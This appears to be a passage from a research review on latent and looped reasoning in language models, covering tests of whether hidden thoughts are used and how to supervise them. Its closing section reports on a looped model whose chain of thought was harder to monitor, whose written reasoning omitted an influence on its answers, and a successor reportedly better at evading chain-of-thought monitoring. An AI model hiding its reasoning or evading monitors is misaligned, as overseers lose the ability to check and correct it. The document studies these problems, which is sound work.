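Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for known solutions in latent thoughts to test whether their contents are arbitrary when a model does use them. They applied the output matrix to each thought, kept the ten highest-scoring tokens, and searched these for the numbers in a reference solution. They worked backwards from the answer and required the inputs of each step to appear before its result.

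In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The crosswords take $10 \times 3 = 30$ minutes and the sudokus take $5 \times 8 = 40$, so the total is $30 + 40 = 70$. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, the top token was 30 for one thought, 40 for a later one and 70 for one after that.

When the search could take a step's inputs from either the question or the thoughts, it found at least one complete valid solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered GSM8k-Aug problems across the four models. Without numbers from the question, the rate fell from 93% to 65% for the Coconut version of GPT-2 and from 65–71% to 8–17% for the other three models. Those three mostly stored the results of steps and not their inputs. This makes sense, since the models can look up the inputs in the question, but it means that their thoughts alone rarely contain the whole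 solution.

The search rarely found solutions by chance. For each problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps, and found any of them only 2% to 8% of the time. When the model's answer was wrong, they found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases.

Another test checked whether a thought responds to the question as a real calculation would. If a thought appears to hold $10 \times 3 = 30$, changing the 10 in the question to 12 should change the thought's top number to 36. The method generates a candidate step from the thought and the question, without a reference solution, and then tries three such changes. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, it found and verified a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step needed only one successful change, and for 67% when each step needed all three. The share was up to 49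 percentage points lower for the Coconut version of Llama.

Many thoughts held 30 in a form that the output matrix could decode, although the loss did not require it. This is evidence against the view that answer-only supervision leaves the contents of thoughts arbitrary. Training history probably explains the result, as with the two skull networks, because both methods also train the model to write out its steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the readable thoughts may be an artefact of this training, so a model that learned latent reasoning without written examples could be much harder to decode.

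Decoding a number from a thought also doesn't show that the answer depends on it. In the three-mode CODI model, the third and fifth of the six thoughts held the intermediate results of three-step problems. Replacing either thought with an average from problems with the same intermediate result left accuracy unchanged. Using an average from problems with a different result lowered accuracy, and in the fifth thought it produced the answer implied by the new number more often than a random vector did. So this model used the decoded numbers, though the new answer appeared in only a minority of cases, perhaps because the question still implied the old one.

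### Why tests of one model disagree

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied Coconut and CODI in models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found a linear map from latent thoughts to close approximations of the hidden states at the ends of written reasoning steps. They concluded that the thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of those steps. They also concluded that changing the thoughts changes the answer, though their interventions support this unevenly.

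| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn one early thought towards a chosen answer | 21.5% |
| Move one early thought along the gradient that favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Transplant all latent thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Transplanting latent thoughts from one problem into another changed only 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed nearly all of them. Chang and colleagues interpret the latent transplants as transferring reasoning plans, because 48.3% of them shifted the model towards the other problem's answer. The latent thoughts resemble reasoning steps, but most answers hardly depend on which problem's thoughts the model receives.

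The arithmetic example shows how such results can be consistent with each other. Each row below describes a model that correctly answers $3 \times 4 + 5$ with 17. The last column shows what happens when the model receives the thought from a problem whose first step gives 20.

| How the model gets 17 | Thought | Can a decoder find 12? | Answer with the thought removed | Answer with the other problem's thought |
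|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to the thought | 12 | Yes | 5 | 25 |
| Subtracts the thought from 5 | −12 | No | 5 | 25 |
| Works out 12 from the question and leaves an unused copy in the thought | 12 | Yes | 17 | 17 |
| Uses the thought, but works out 12 from the question if the thought is missing | 12 | Yes | 17 | 25 |
| Multiplies the product from the question by the thought, which is always 1 | 1 | No | 5 | 17 |

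Decoding tests whether the thought contains a readable number, removal tests whether the model can answer without the thought, and transplanting tests whether the answer changes with the thought's content. A positive result on one test doesn't imply a positive result on another. The results from Chang and colleagues look most like the unused copy, at least for most problems. Coconut on ProsQA also behaves as if the answer doesn't depend on the thoughts. When Jin and colleagues swapped thoughts between problems that differed in one statement and had opposite answers, only two of 2,430 answers changed.

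The last row describes thoughts that the model relies on even though their content does not vary with the problem. *CALR* (2026) reports such a case in a visual latent-reasoning model, whose answers relied on the latent states but were insensitive to their problem-specific content.

The effect of replacing the thoughts also depends on what replaces them. In a CODI version of Llama trained on ProsQA, Jin and colleagues changed 36.9% of answers by setting the thoughts to zero, but only 0.4% by replacing them with their average. The average removes problem-specific information but still resembles the vectors the model normally receives. Zero is unlike anything the model receives in training, so it may disrupt the computation even if the model did not use the thoughts' content.

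Edits guided by the answer have a different weakness. An experimenter who uses the gradient to find a change that favours the correct answer can show that the answer is sensitive to the thought in that direction, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to reason. This could explain why the targeted edits changed more than twice as many answers as complete removal.

### When answers stop following the question

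A model that bypasses its thoughts might still reason properly from the question. Jin and colleagues tested this by editing ProsQA problems. They changed one statement so that the correct answer moved from one candidate, $A$, to the other, $B$, and verified the change with a search algorithm. Such an edit was possible for 405 of the 500 test problems. They then measured counterfactual responsiveness, the share of originally correct answers that changed as they should:

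$$\text{CFR} = \Pr\big(\hat{y}(x') = B \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) = A\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x'$ the edited one, and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer. Among versions of GPT-2, responsiveness was 0.725 for written reasoning, 0.166 for Coconut, 0.038 for CODI and 0.003 for direct answers. Coconut had the highest accuracy on the original questions, but it usually kept its old answer when the edit made that answer wrong.

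Jin and colleagues could also edit 345 of these problems without changing the correct answer. Coconut's accuracy was 96.8% after those edits and 20.9% after edits that changed the answer, so the edits did not confuse the model in general. A model can get the unchanged answers right by ignoring the edits, so the results are consistent with Coconut using a shortcut, but they could also mean that it generalises poorly to edited problems.

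Coconut became unresponsive during training. In this experiment, its curriculum moved to the next stage every five epochs (passes over the training data). During the stages with two and three latent thoughts, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while responsiveness fell from 0.695 to 0.283. Responsiveness fell most sharply, by 0.31, in the first epoch with three thoughts, and it fell by 0.45 and 0.39 at the same point in two more training runs.

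Each new stage removes the text target for one more written step. Problems with three steps lost the most responsiveness at the third stage, when they had no written steps left. Longer problems still had written steps and lost less. CODI, which uses six thoughts from the start, had almost no responsiveness at any point in training.

To test whether the change of stage caused the drop in responsiveness, Jin and colleagues kept the model at two latent thoughts for six extra epochs. Responsiveness stayed between 0.64 and 0.69, then fell from 0.65 to 0.44 in the first epoch with three thoughts. Further training alone therefore did not cause the drop, and delaying the change of stage only postponed it.

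They then tried two ways to preserve responsiveness. Latent supervision trained each thought towards the first word-piece of the concept reached by the written step it replaced. Replay kept mixing in examples from earlier stages, so some steps still appeared as text. The table shows the results at the end of training for runs that used these methods from the first latent stage. In the partly written condition, the model used two latent thoughts and could write any later steps as text.

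| Training | Accuracy, fully latent | Responsiveness, fully latent | Accuracy, partly written | Responsiveness, partly written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.896 | 0.101 | 0.895 | 0.101 |
| Latent supervision | 0.956 | 0.296 | 0.846 | 0.274 |
| Replay | 0.917 | 0.093 | 0.836 | 0.532 |
| Both | 0.958 | 0.282 | 0.880 | 0.555 |

Latent supervision nearly tripled responsiveness in the fully latent condition, but responsiveness stayed far below the 0.725 for written reasoning. Replay had no effect in that condition. It produced a large gain only when the model wrote out later steps, so it preserved the model's ability to reason in text, but this ability did not carry over to the latent thoughts. These runs used one small model and one task, and Jin and colleagues present them as a proof of concept.

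Low responsiveness means that a model often does not follow the required reasoning path, through its thoughts or in any other way, even when its accuracy is above 95%. High responsiveness is less informative, since the model could follow the edit by working directly from the question instead of reasoning through its thoughts.

### Weak and strong supervision

If answer-only supervision permits the shortcut, supervising the thoughts more closely might prevent it. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods it classes as weakly supervised, Coconut and CODI, with two that give latent thoughts targets taken from the written reasoning. SIM-CoT trains a decoder to reconstruct a written step from each thought, and CoLaR trains the thoughts to match averages of several token representations.

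Cui and colleagues added very strong random noise to a latent embedding after the latent reasoning ended, then let the model answer. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.2 1B before and after the noise.

| Method | Supervision | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 37.0% → 20.6% | 99.4% → 99.4% |
| CODI | Weak | 55.6% → 27.5% | 100% → 99.6% |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 56.0% → 10.1% | 100% → 97.6% |
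| CoLaR | Strong | 25.2% → 3.3% | 98.2% → 60.9% |
| Written reasoning | Text targets | 61.7% → 0.03% | 90.6% → 0.4% |

On GSM8K, the strongly supervised models lost a larger share of their accuracy. With GPT-2 the difference was much less clear, since all four latent methods fell to between 3% and 9%. On ProsQA, only CoLaR fell substantially. SIM-CoT had a target for every step, but its answers hardly depended on its thoughts. As with the unused copy in the arithmetic example, a target can make a thought contain the right step without making the answer depend on it.

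A large fall in accuracy on the noise test is ambiguous, because the noise can disrupt the output as well as the reasoning. ProsQA questions offer two candidates, so a model that lost its reasoning should still be right about half the time. Accuracy with written reasoning fell to 0.4%, which means that the noise disrupted the output itself. The noise vector was about 100 times as long as an ordinary latent embedding, so a small fall is good evidence that the model did not need what the noise destroyed. For CoLaR, the removal test agrees with the noise test, because its accuracy on ProsQA also fell to about 50% when Cui and colleagues allowed it no latent thoughts.

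Cui and colleagues also changed Coconut's training without giving the thoughts targets of their own. They kept using examples from earlier stages, and in the early stages they applied the loss only to the next written step, leaving out later steps and the answer. With both changes, noise lowered accuracy on ProsQA from 93.6% to 4.4%, but accuracy stayed above 93% with either change alone. This fits the idea that an early loss on the answer trains the model to answer directly from the question, although 4.4% is again too low to reflect lost reasoning alone.

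They argue that strong supervision makes the thoughts less able to represent several possible solutions. When they sampled 100 answers per problem from GPT-2, a modified Coconut gave 15.8 different answers on average and CoLaR gave 3.2. But variety did not consistently fall as supervision became stronger. SIM-CoT gave slightly more different answers than CODI with GPT-2 (13.6 against 13.0), and CoLaR gave more than CODI with Llama (7.6 against 6.4).

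More variety did not make the modified Coconut more accurate. When it sampled 100 answers to each GSM8K problem after five latent steps, at least one was correct on 69% of problems, compared with 44% after five written steps. But the most common answer was correct on only 39% of problems after latent steps, compared with 44% after written steps.

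## Giving latent states their own targets

If training controls only what a loss depends on, a loss computed on the latent thoughts should control them. A norm penalty controlled scale in Sharma and Vu's looped models. Controlling a whole latent thought is harder, because it has hundreds or thousands of entries and nobody knows what their values should be.

In *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug without targets for its latent thoughts. They used a loss on the answer and no written steps. This is stricter than Coconut's training, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them. Two latent versions scored 9.8% and 18.3%, compared with 18.7% for a model trained to answer directly and 43.1% for one trained on written reasoning.

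Chen and colleagues describe two failures. In the first, which they call gradient attenuation, the answer loss had a sizeable gradient at the first thought and very little at the later ones. Distance from the answer can't alone explain this, since the first thought is the furthest away. They conclude that the model relied on the first thought and made little use of the others. The second failure is drift. During training, the thoughts moved away from the region of hidden-state space that written reasoning occupies. Drift alone need not do harm, because a thought doesn't have to resemble text, but a decoder trained to reconstruct the written steps from the finished thoughts recovered little.

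### Kinds of target

Chen and colleagues divide the remedies into trajectory supervision and space supervision. Trajectory supervision applies the loss to text that follows the thoughts, as Coconut's curriculum does. With $k$ thoughts $h_1, \dots, h_k$ in place of the first $k$ written steps, the loss is

$$L_k = -\sum_{j>k} \log p(S_j \mid x, h_{1:k}, S_{k+1:j-1})$$

where $x$ is the question and $S_j$ is the $j$-th written step. The thoughts still have no targets of their own, but the nearest loss is now on the next step instead of a distant answer.

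Space supervision compares each thought with the step it replaces. The table gives the main loss terms for a single latent state $h$, along with a reward term used in reinforcement learning. The last column follows from the definition of visibility.

| Target | Loss term | What the loss does not depend on |
|---|---|---|
| A text token $w$ | $-\log p(w \mid h)$ | Anything the readout removes, such as scale |
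| A written step $S$, through a decoder $D$ | $-\log D(S \mid h)$ | Anything the decoder ignores |
| A reference vector $e$, by squared distance | $\lVert h - e \rVert^2$ | Nothing |
| A reference vector $e$, by cosine | $1 - \cos(h, e)$ | Scale |
| A reward $A$ for a sampled token $y$ | $-A \log p(y \mid h)$ | Anything the readout removes |

Squared distance lowered accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiments. It depends on every entry of the thought, so it should have worked best if exposure were all that mattered.

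| Training | Accuracy on GSM8k-Aug |
|---|---|
| Answer loss only, thoughts added gradually | 18.7% |
| Trajectory supervision | 31.2% |
| Trajectory supervision and squared distance | 23.2% |
| Trajectory supervision and reconstruction, one vector per step | 34.9% |
| Trajectory supervision and reconstruction, two vectors per step | 39.1% |
| Written reasoning | 43.1% |

The reference vector for a step was the average of its token embeddings, which does not preserve token order, so "12 − 5" and "5 − 12" had the same vector. Chen and colleagues gave a model the correct averages and trained it to produce the answer. It scored only 41.2%, although a model given the correct steps as text could copy the answer from the last one. The averages were therefore poor targets. The model trained to produce them scored far lower still, at 23.2%, so it must also have failed to match them or lost something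 else in the attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that a small squared error can be spread over many entries and still leave the vector pointing the wrong way.

Reconstruction helped only when combined with trajectory supervision. Adding it to the answer loss alone gave 18.2%, and the separate decoder could not recover the steps from those thoughts either. Even when a loss depends on a variable, training may not find weights that bring the variable near its target. The training procedure mattered about as much as the choice of target. Trajectory supervision reached 31.2% when Chen and colleagues reset the optimiser's running averages at each new stage, and 24.7% when they did not.

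Across their models, accuracy was higher where the separate decoder reconstructed the steps better. They interpret this to mean that reasoning is limited by the information in the thoughts. The comparison covers only a few training methods, one small model and one kind of problem.

### A token for every latent position

In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) had more success with token targets. Their method, LOTUS, combines looping with latent thoughts. The model receives the question followed by 150 blank positions, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each written step. It processes all the blank positions together, adds the result to their starting embeddings, and repeats this for six loops. The step loss then compares each final state with one token of the written solution:

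$$L_{\text{step}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,j} \log p(T_{ij} \mid h_{ij})$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the $j$-th token of step $i$, $h_{ij}$ is the latent state at the matching position, and $N$ is the number of tokens with targets. A second loss trains the model to answer from the question and the latent states. At test time, the model never converts those states to text.

With Llama 3.2 3B, LOTUS scored 70.0% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for written reasoning and 62.3% for a combination of CODI and SIM-CoT. On three other arithmetic tests, it averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning. Its reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the training solutions used full sentences, the two methods scored 68.1% and 68.4%, and LOTUS finished this phase 6.9 times faster.

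The targets in the step loss contributed 6.7 points of this improvement, since the same looped model scored 63.3% when trained with only the answer loss. Answering directly scored 38.3%, so most of the improvement came without any targets. Answer-only supervision doesn't always fail as badly as it did in Chen and colleagues' GPT-2, though the two experiments differ in model size, number of latent positions and use of loops.

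Applying the step loss to the states during the loops, instead of only after the last one, lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 68.2%. Fan and colleagues suggest that waiting until the end lets the early blocks refine fully. They also tried a separate decoder that reconstructed the first step after the first loop, the second after the second, and so on. This scored 69.9%, while reconstructing every step after the last loop scored 68.4%, so spreading the targets over the loops helped when they used the decoder.

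The form of the latent states depended on the readout used in training. With the model's own readout, the most probable token at a LOTUS position matched the reference solution 70.9% of the time. In the version trained with a decoder, applying the decoder's output layer directly to the states found the right token only 12.4% of the time, while running the full decoder on its own output found it 64.5% of the time. The two models were equally accurate, so the poor direct readout did not mean that the states lacked the content.

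LOTUS's answers clearly depend on the latent computation. The trained model's accuracy fell to 51.4% with one position per block instead of 25, and to 22.7% with one loop. Neither test shows that the answer depends on the particular numbers that the readout finds.

### Targets for each loop

Some tasks come with correct intermediate states. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses arithmetic on a graph of variables, with every result reduced modulo 23. In one example, four variables have the values 20, 2, 6 and 14. The next layer of the graph computes $20 + 2 = 22$, $2 + 6 = 8$ and $6 \times 14 = 84$, which becomes 15. A further layer computes $22 \times 8 = 176$, which also becomes 15. The program that generates the problem computes all these values, so they can serve as targets for a looped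 model's internal states as the model works through the graph.

Altabaa and colleagues trained on graphs of up to 32 variables and tested on graphs of up to 128, counting an answer as correct only if every variable was right. They report perfect generalisation to graphs several times larger than the training graphs, while models trained on written steps deteriorated quickly. Their method also varies the number of loops with problem size, forces the latent states into discrete codes, and trains the model to correct errors, so the success is due to the combination. The discrete codes may matter as much as the targets, because they keep the states in the same form at every depth and so limit drift through the architecture instead of the loss.

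When no such values exist, a trainer can apply the final readout to every intermediate state. Truong, Chang and colleagues, in *Designing Training Objectives for Iterative Reasoning Agents*, do this with a shared readout and auxiliary losses at every step. They report near-perfect results on sums longer than those in training, a gain of 7.4 percentage points on mazes, and a 6.6-fold speedup from stopping early. They argue that a loss on the final state alone leaves intermediate states unconstrained. Sharma and Vu's experiments qualify this, because even a loss at every step does not constrain what the shared readout hides.

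Reinforcement learning is a related option. In GRPO, a common method, the model samples several answers to a question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. An answer's advantage $A$ is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one.

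Applied to Ouro, GRPO uses only the probability from the last loop. Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, replaced it with a weighted sum over all the loops:

$$A \log P^{(4)}(y) \quad\longrightarrow\quad A \sum_{t=1}^{4} \omega_t \log P^{(t)}(y)$$

Here $P^{(t)}(y)$ is the probability of the sampled token after loop $t$, and the weights $\omega_t$ are Ouro's exit probabilities. Both methods used the same mathematics problems for training.

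| Model | Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | None added | 73.2% | 16.7% | 12.1% |
| Ouro-1.4B | GRPO | 77.4% | 16.7% | 14.7% |
| Ouro-1.4B | Reward on every loop | 81.2% | 26.7% | 26.8% |
| Ouro-2.6B | None added | 75.6% | 13.3% | 18.7% |
| Ouro-2.6B | GRPO | 79.0% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Reward on every loop | 86.0% | 33.3% | 38.4% |

Williams and Tureci call this rewarding latent thoughts, but the reward applies to each loop's probability for the same written token. It favours loops that predict a correct answer's tokens early, and is not based on any other reasoning in the hidden state.

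Part of the gain may come from the new method learning to write shorter answers, which Williams and Tureci identify as its main advantage. All the tests had a token limit that long answers could exceed. GPQA is a science test with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. GRPO scored 14.7% and 19.7%, which suggests that many of its answers were unfinished or in a form that the marking program could not read. On the mathematics tests, GRPO's token limit was at least as high as the new method's.

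### Closer targets, worse answers

Latent visual reasoning is the clearest case in which training reached a target without any benefit. A model receives an image and a question, produces several latent states, and then answers. A loss pulls each state towards an embedding of the relevant part of the image. Researchers had treated closeness to this target as a measure of quality. *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) tested that assumption on five versions of a three-billion-parameter model, using a squared-distance loss added to the answer loss with a weight of 0.1.

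| Version | Cosine with target | Accuracy on V*Bench | Change when latent states are set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 |
| Noise added to the inputs | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 |
| Target loss removed late in training | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 |
| Two-stage targets | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 |
| Three-stage targets | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 |

V*Bench tests visual search in cluttered scenes, and the changes are in percentage points. The correlation between cosine and accuracy is −0.94, but it is based on only five models and comes almost entirely from the two staged versions. Those versions first match a wider region of the image and then the relevant one, so they differ from the others in more than how close the match is. Among the other three, the version with the lowest cosine was also the least accurate, by a small margin. The experiment shows that a closer match can accompany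 a much worse model, but it doesn't establish that the closer match makes the model worse.

The third version started from a partly trained standard model and continued with the answer loss alone. The cosine similarity between its states and their targets finished at 0.464, against 0.555 for the standard version, while accuracy hardly differed. The target loss had been holding the states near their targets, and they moved away once it was removed.

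The answers barely depended on the latent states in any version. When Zhang and colleagues set the states to zero, added noise to them, or replaced them with states from another example, accuracy changed by no more than about four points. In the standard version, a linear classifier predicted the correct option 69.1% of the time from the state that produced the answer, but only 32.5% of the time from the latent state passed back into the model.

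Yet accuracy varied by almost 15 points between versions. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the target loss changes the weights that produce the latent states, and the model uses the same weights to process the image and produce the answer. The explanation is indirect, but it fits the subliminal-learning experiments, where training on one output altered another through shared weights. A target loss may improve or harm a model without the latent state carrying any reasoning, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the target worked as intended.

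### Content and use

The toy model of $ab + c$ makes the problem precise. Its thought is $z = \gamma ab$ and its answer is $\hat{y} = \alpha z + \beta ab + c$, where $\alpha$ sets the use of the thought and $\beta$ the direct route from the question. Now give the thought the correct target by adding

$$\frac{\mu}{2}(z - ab)^2$$

to the loss, where $\mu$ sets the strength of the target. This term pushes $\gamma$ to 1, so the thought comes to hold the product. Its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero. The model can satisfy both losses with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, holding a perfect intermediate result that it never consults.

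The target can still encourage the model to use the thought, although it doesn't require the model to do so. Suppose the target brings $\gamma$ to 1 before the model has learned to answer. The gradients on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are then equal, so training that starts from $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$ ends at $\alpha = 0.55$ and $\beta = 0.45$. The thought now supplies 55% of the product, compared with about 6% without a target. This may be why the latent supervision in Jin and colleagues' experiment made answers more responsive to the question, but still far less responsive than with written reasoning.

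*CALR* makes the same argument in general terms. A typical training objective has one term that scores the answer given the question and the thoughts, and another for what the thoughts contain. The answering component can minimise the first term without using the content of the thoughts, even when the thoughts satisfy the second. *CALR* demonstrates this with two earlier systems that compress images of written reasoning. RoT uses continuous vectors trained towards features of those images, and DLR uses a limited vocabulary of discrete codes. The table gives accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems, with *CALR*'s own method in the last row.

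| System | Unchanged | Another problem's thoughts | Thoughts removed | Question removed when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoT | 43.0% | 42.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| DLR | 53.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| CALR | 64.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 61.9% |

RoT needed latent thoughts to produce its answers, but they didn't have to come from the same problem, and a decoder recovered only 1% of the correct arithmetic steps from the thoughts. DLR's codes contained 53% of the steps, but removing the codes hardly changed the answers. DLR is a real counterpart to the toy model with $\alpha = 0$.

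The remedy is to train with an answer loss that the direct route cannot lower. The method first compresses images of correct written solutions into 32 vectors and trains a reader to recover both the answer and the solution from these vectors, without seeing the question. It then freezes the reader and trains the model to generate such vectors $z$ from the question, using the loss

$$-\log p(y \mid z) - \eta \log p(c \mid z) - \lambda \log D(c \mid z)$$

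Here $y$ is the answer, $c$ is the written solution, $D$ is a frozen decoder that converts images to text, and $\eta$ and $\lambda$ are weights. None of these terms includes the question, so information about the problem can reach the reader only through $z$. In the main version, the model itself also learns to answer from the question and the vectors together. The method hides the question from it during part of training.

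On the full GSM8K test set, this version scored 63.8%, compared with 37.8% for RoT, 48.0% for DLR and 26.2% for direct answers. Written reasoning scored 81.2%. Removing the frozen reader's losses in the last phase of training lowered accuracy to 56.3%.

A model can satisfy a reader that isn't given the question simply by putting the finished answer in the vectors. That would explain the drop to 1.4% when the model received another problem's thoughts. A decoder recovered 74% of the correct steps, but the model might have stored those steps alongside an answer it had worked out separately.

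A substitution test addresses this objection. The model generates its vectors in four blocks, each dependent on the earlier ones. Suppose the original problem computes $3 \times 4 = 12$ and then $12 + 5 = 17$, while a donor problem computes 20 and then $20 - 3 = 17$. If later blocks build on the intermediate result, inserting the donor's block should lead to $20 + 5 = 25$, which is the answer to neither problem. *CALR* ran this test on two sets of 120 problems. When the model regenerated the later blocks, the expected answer appeared in 75% of cases in one set and 80% in the other. When the block was replaced only in the reader's input and the later blocks were not regenerated, that answer appeared in 0.8% of cases. This is strong evidence that the model reasons from the contents of its vectors on the selected problems.

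Hiding the question only while recovering the steps would still let the model answer without relying on its latent thoughts. In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a model to translate its latent thoughts into text without seeing the question, which forces the thoughts to contain the solution. But the model still sees the question along with the thoughts when it is trained to answer, so it can answer directly from the question.

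### When the correct state is unknown

Zhao and colleagues note that a continuous thought has no human-readable correct value. Nearly all the targets above therefore come from written reasoning, which someone must first supply. *CALR* trained on about 385,000 questions with worked solutions and used more than 800,000 other solutions to learn its compression.

A written solution is also only one of several that would work. If a problem has two independent first steps and half the training solutions begin with each, training on token targets leads the model to give each step a probability of 0.5. If the targets are instead the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and the loss is squared distance, the best single prediction is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which corresponds to neither step. Token targets evidently left some room for alternatives in LOTUS, since Fan and colleagues found that it gave more probability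 to numbers from valid alternative solutions than to random numbers, though less than to numbers from the reference solution.

SIM-CoT also has trouble with the number of steps, because it assigns one written step to each thought. A long solution has too many steps, and a short one leaves thoughts without targets. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that thoughts in earlier methods often collapsed into two alternating groups or became nearly identical towards the end. The paper's method matches thoughts to written tokens through learned reference points called prototypes. Each thought and each token receives a distribution over the prototypes, and a loss trains the two sets to predict each other's distributions. A thought can match several tokens, and a token can match several thoughts. With GPT-2, this method scored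 44.4% on GSM8K, compared with 42.1% for SIM-CoT and 42.5% for written reasoning. With Llama 3.2 1B, it scored 56.6%, only half a point above SIM-CoT and below the 63.0% of written reasoning.

Imitating text may also limit what latent reasoning can achieve. When Chen and colleagues replaced every written token with its own latent vector, accuracy approached that of written reasoning but did not exceed it. They suggest that a model would have to go beyond copying the written solution to do better.

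Grading intermediate states does not require a reference solution. Williams and Tureci describe an earlier method, LSRL, that converts each of Huginn's intermediate states into text and has another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, score it. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.27% but required calls to a second model throughout training. The grader scores only the text, so hidden states that decode to the same words receive the same score.

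## Deployed looped models and the oversight of hidden reasoning

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had given its next model, GPT-6 Astra, an architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model two days later. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method as recurrent depth, also called looping, used in part of the model.

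A looped reasoning model still writes out its chain of thought as text, but it does more computation before each token. The report caused alarm because AI companies use written reasoning to check what their models are doing.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes Pachocki saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't calculate Astra's depth from this comparison. Pachocki promised more details.

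OpenAI's staff have therefore acknowledged some looping. But their statements quoted in the press omit how many loops Astra runs, which loops have a loss, and whether the model normalises its state between loops. Sharma and Vu's argument depends on these details, so nobody can tell from the statements whether Astra has a readout blind spot.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not discuss architecture. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests. OpenAI gave Astra tasks and then asked another model, the monitor, about Astra's behaviour, for example whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw Astra's chain of thought, its actions, or both.

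The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths when it saw only the chain of thought. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but persisted in two tests. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but its written reasoning gave a rationale that didn't mention this influence. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

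The cause of the lower monitorability is disputed. Kahn quotes Pachocki as expecting monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". OpenAI makes a narrower claim in the system card, where it is "quite confident" that architecture does not account for one change, Astra's greater ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the cause unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor.

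Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, which is one reason to take depth seriously. More computation per token should have this effect, and a model that can do a task with less written reasoning may well write less. But better training could also increase what a model can do without written reasoning, so separating the two explanations would require comparing two models that differ only in their number of loops.

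The trend seems to have continued. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that a later model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, they had been raising concerns about the legibility of OpenAI's models' reasoning, among other things. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about raising concerns. The researchers dispute this.

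### Looping or depth

Critics object that a looped block feeds its output back into itself without turning it into text, so no person or automated monitor can read that part of the reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in hidden states. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that other companies might take the method further even if OpenAI does not.

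The reply is that ordinary transformers also compute between tokens, and looping only adds more of this computation. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network does as much unread computation as an ordinary eight-layer transformer, which nobody would have objected to building.

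In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) also questions the link between looping and hidden reasoning. According to the news site Sify, he says that looping has appeared in research for years and that it would be premature to conclude that looping is what hides Astra's reasoning.

The comparison with an ordinary transformer is correct in that the loss acts no more directly on the middle layers of an eight-layer transformer than on the intermediate states of a looped one. But adding layers to an ordinary transformer means training a larger model, whereas the designer of a looped model can add loops without adding weights. Critics worry about the precedent because, even if Astra is only moderately deep, its successors could be much deeper with few extra parameters, provided that the extra loops prove useful.

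### Measuring unread computation

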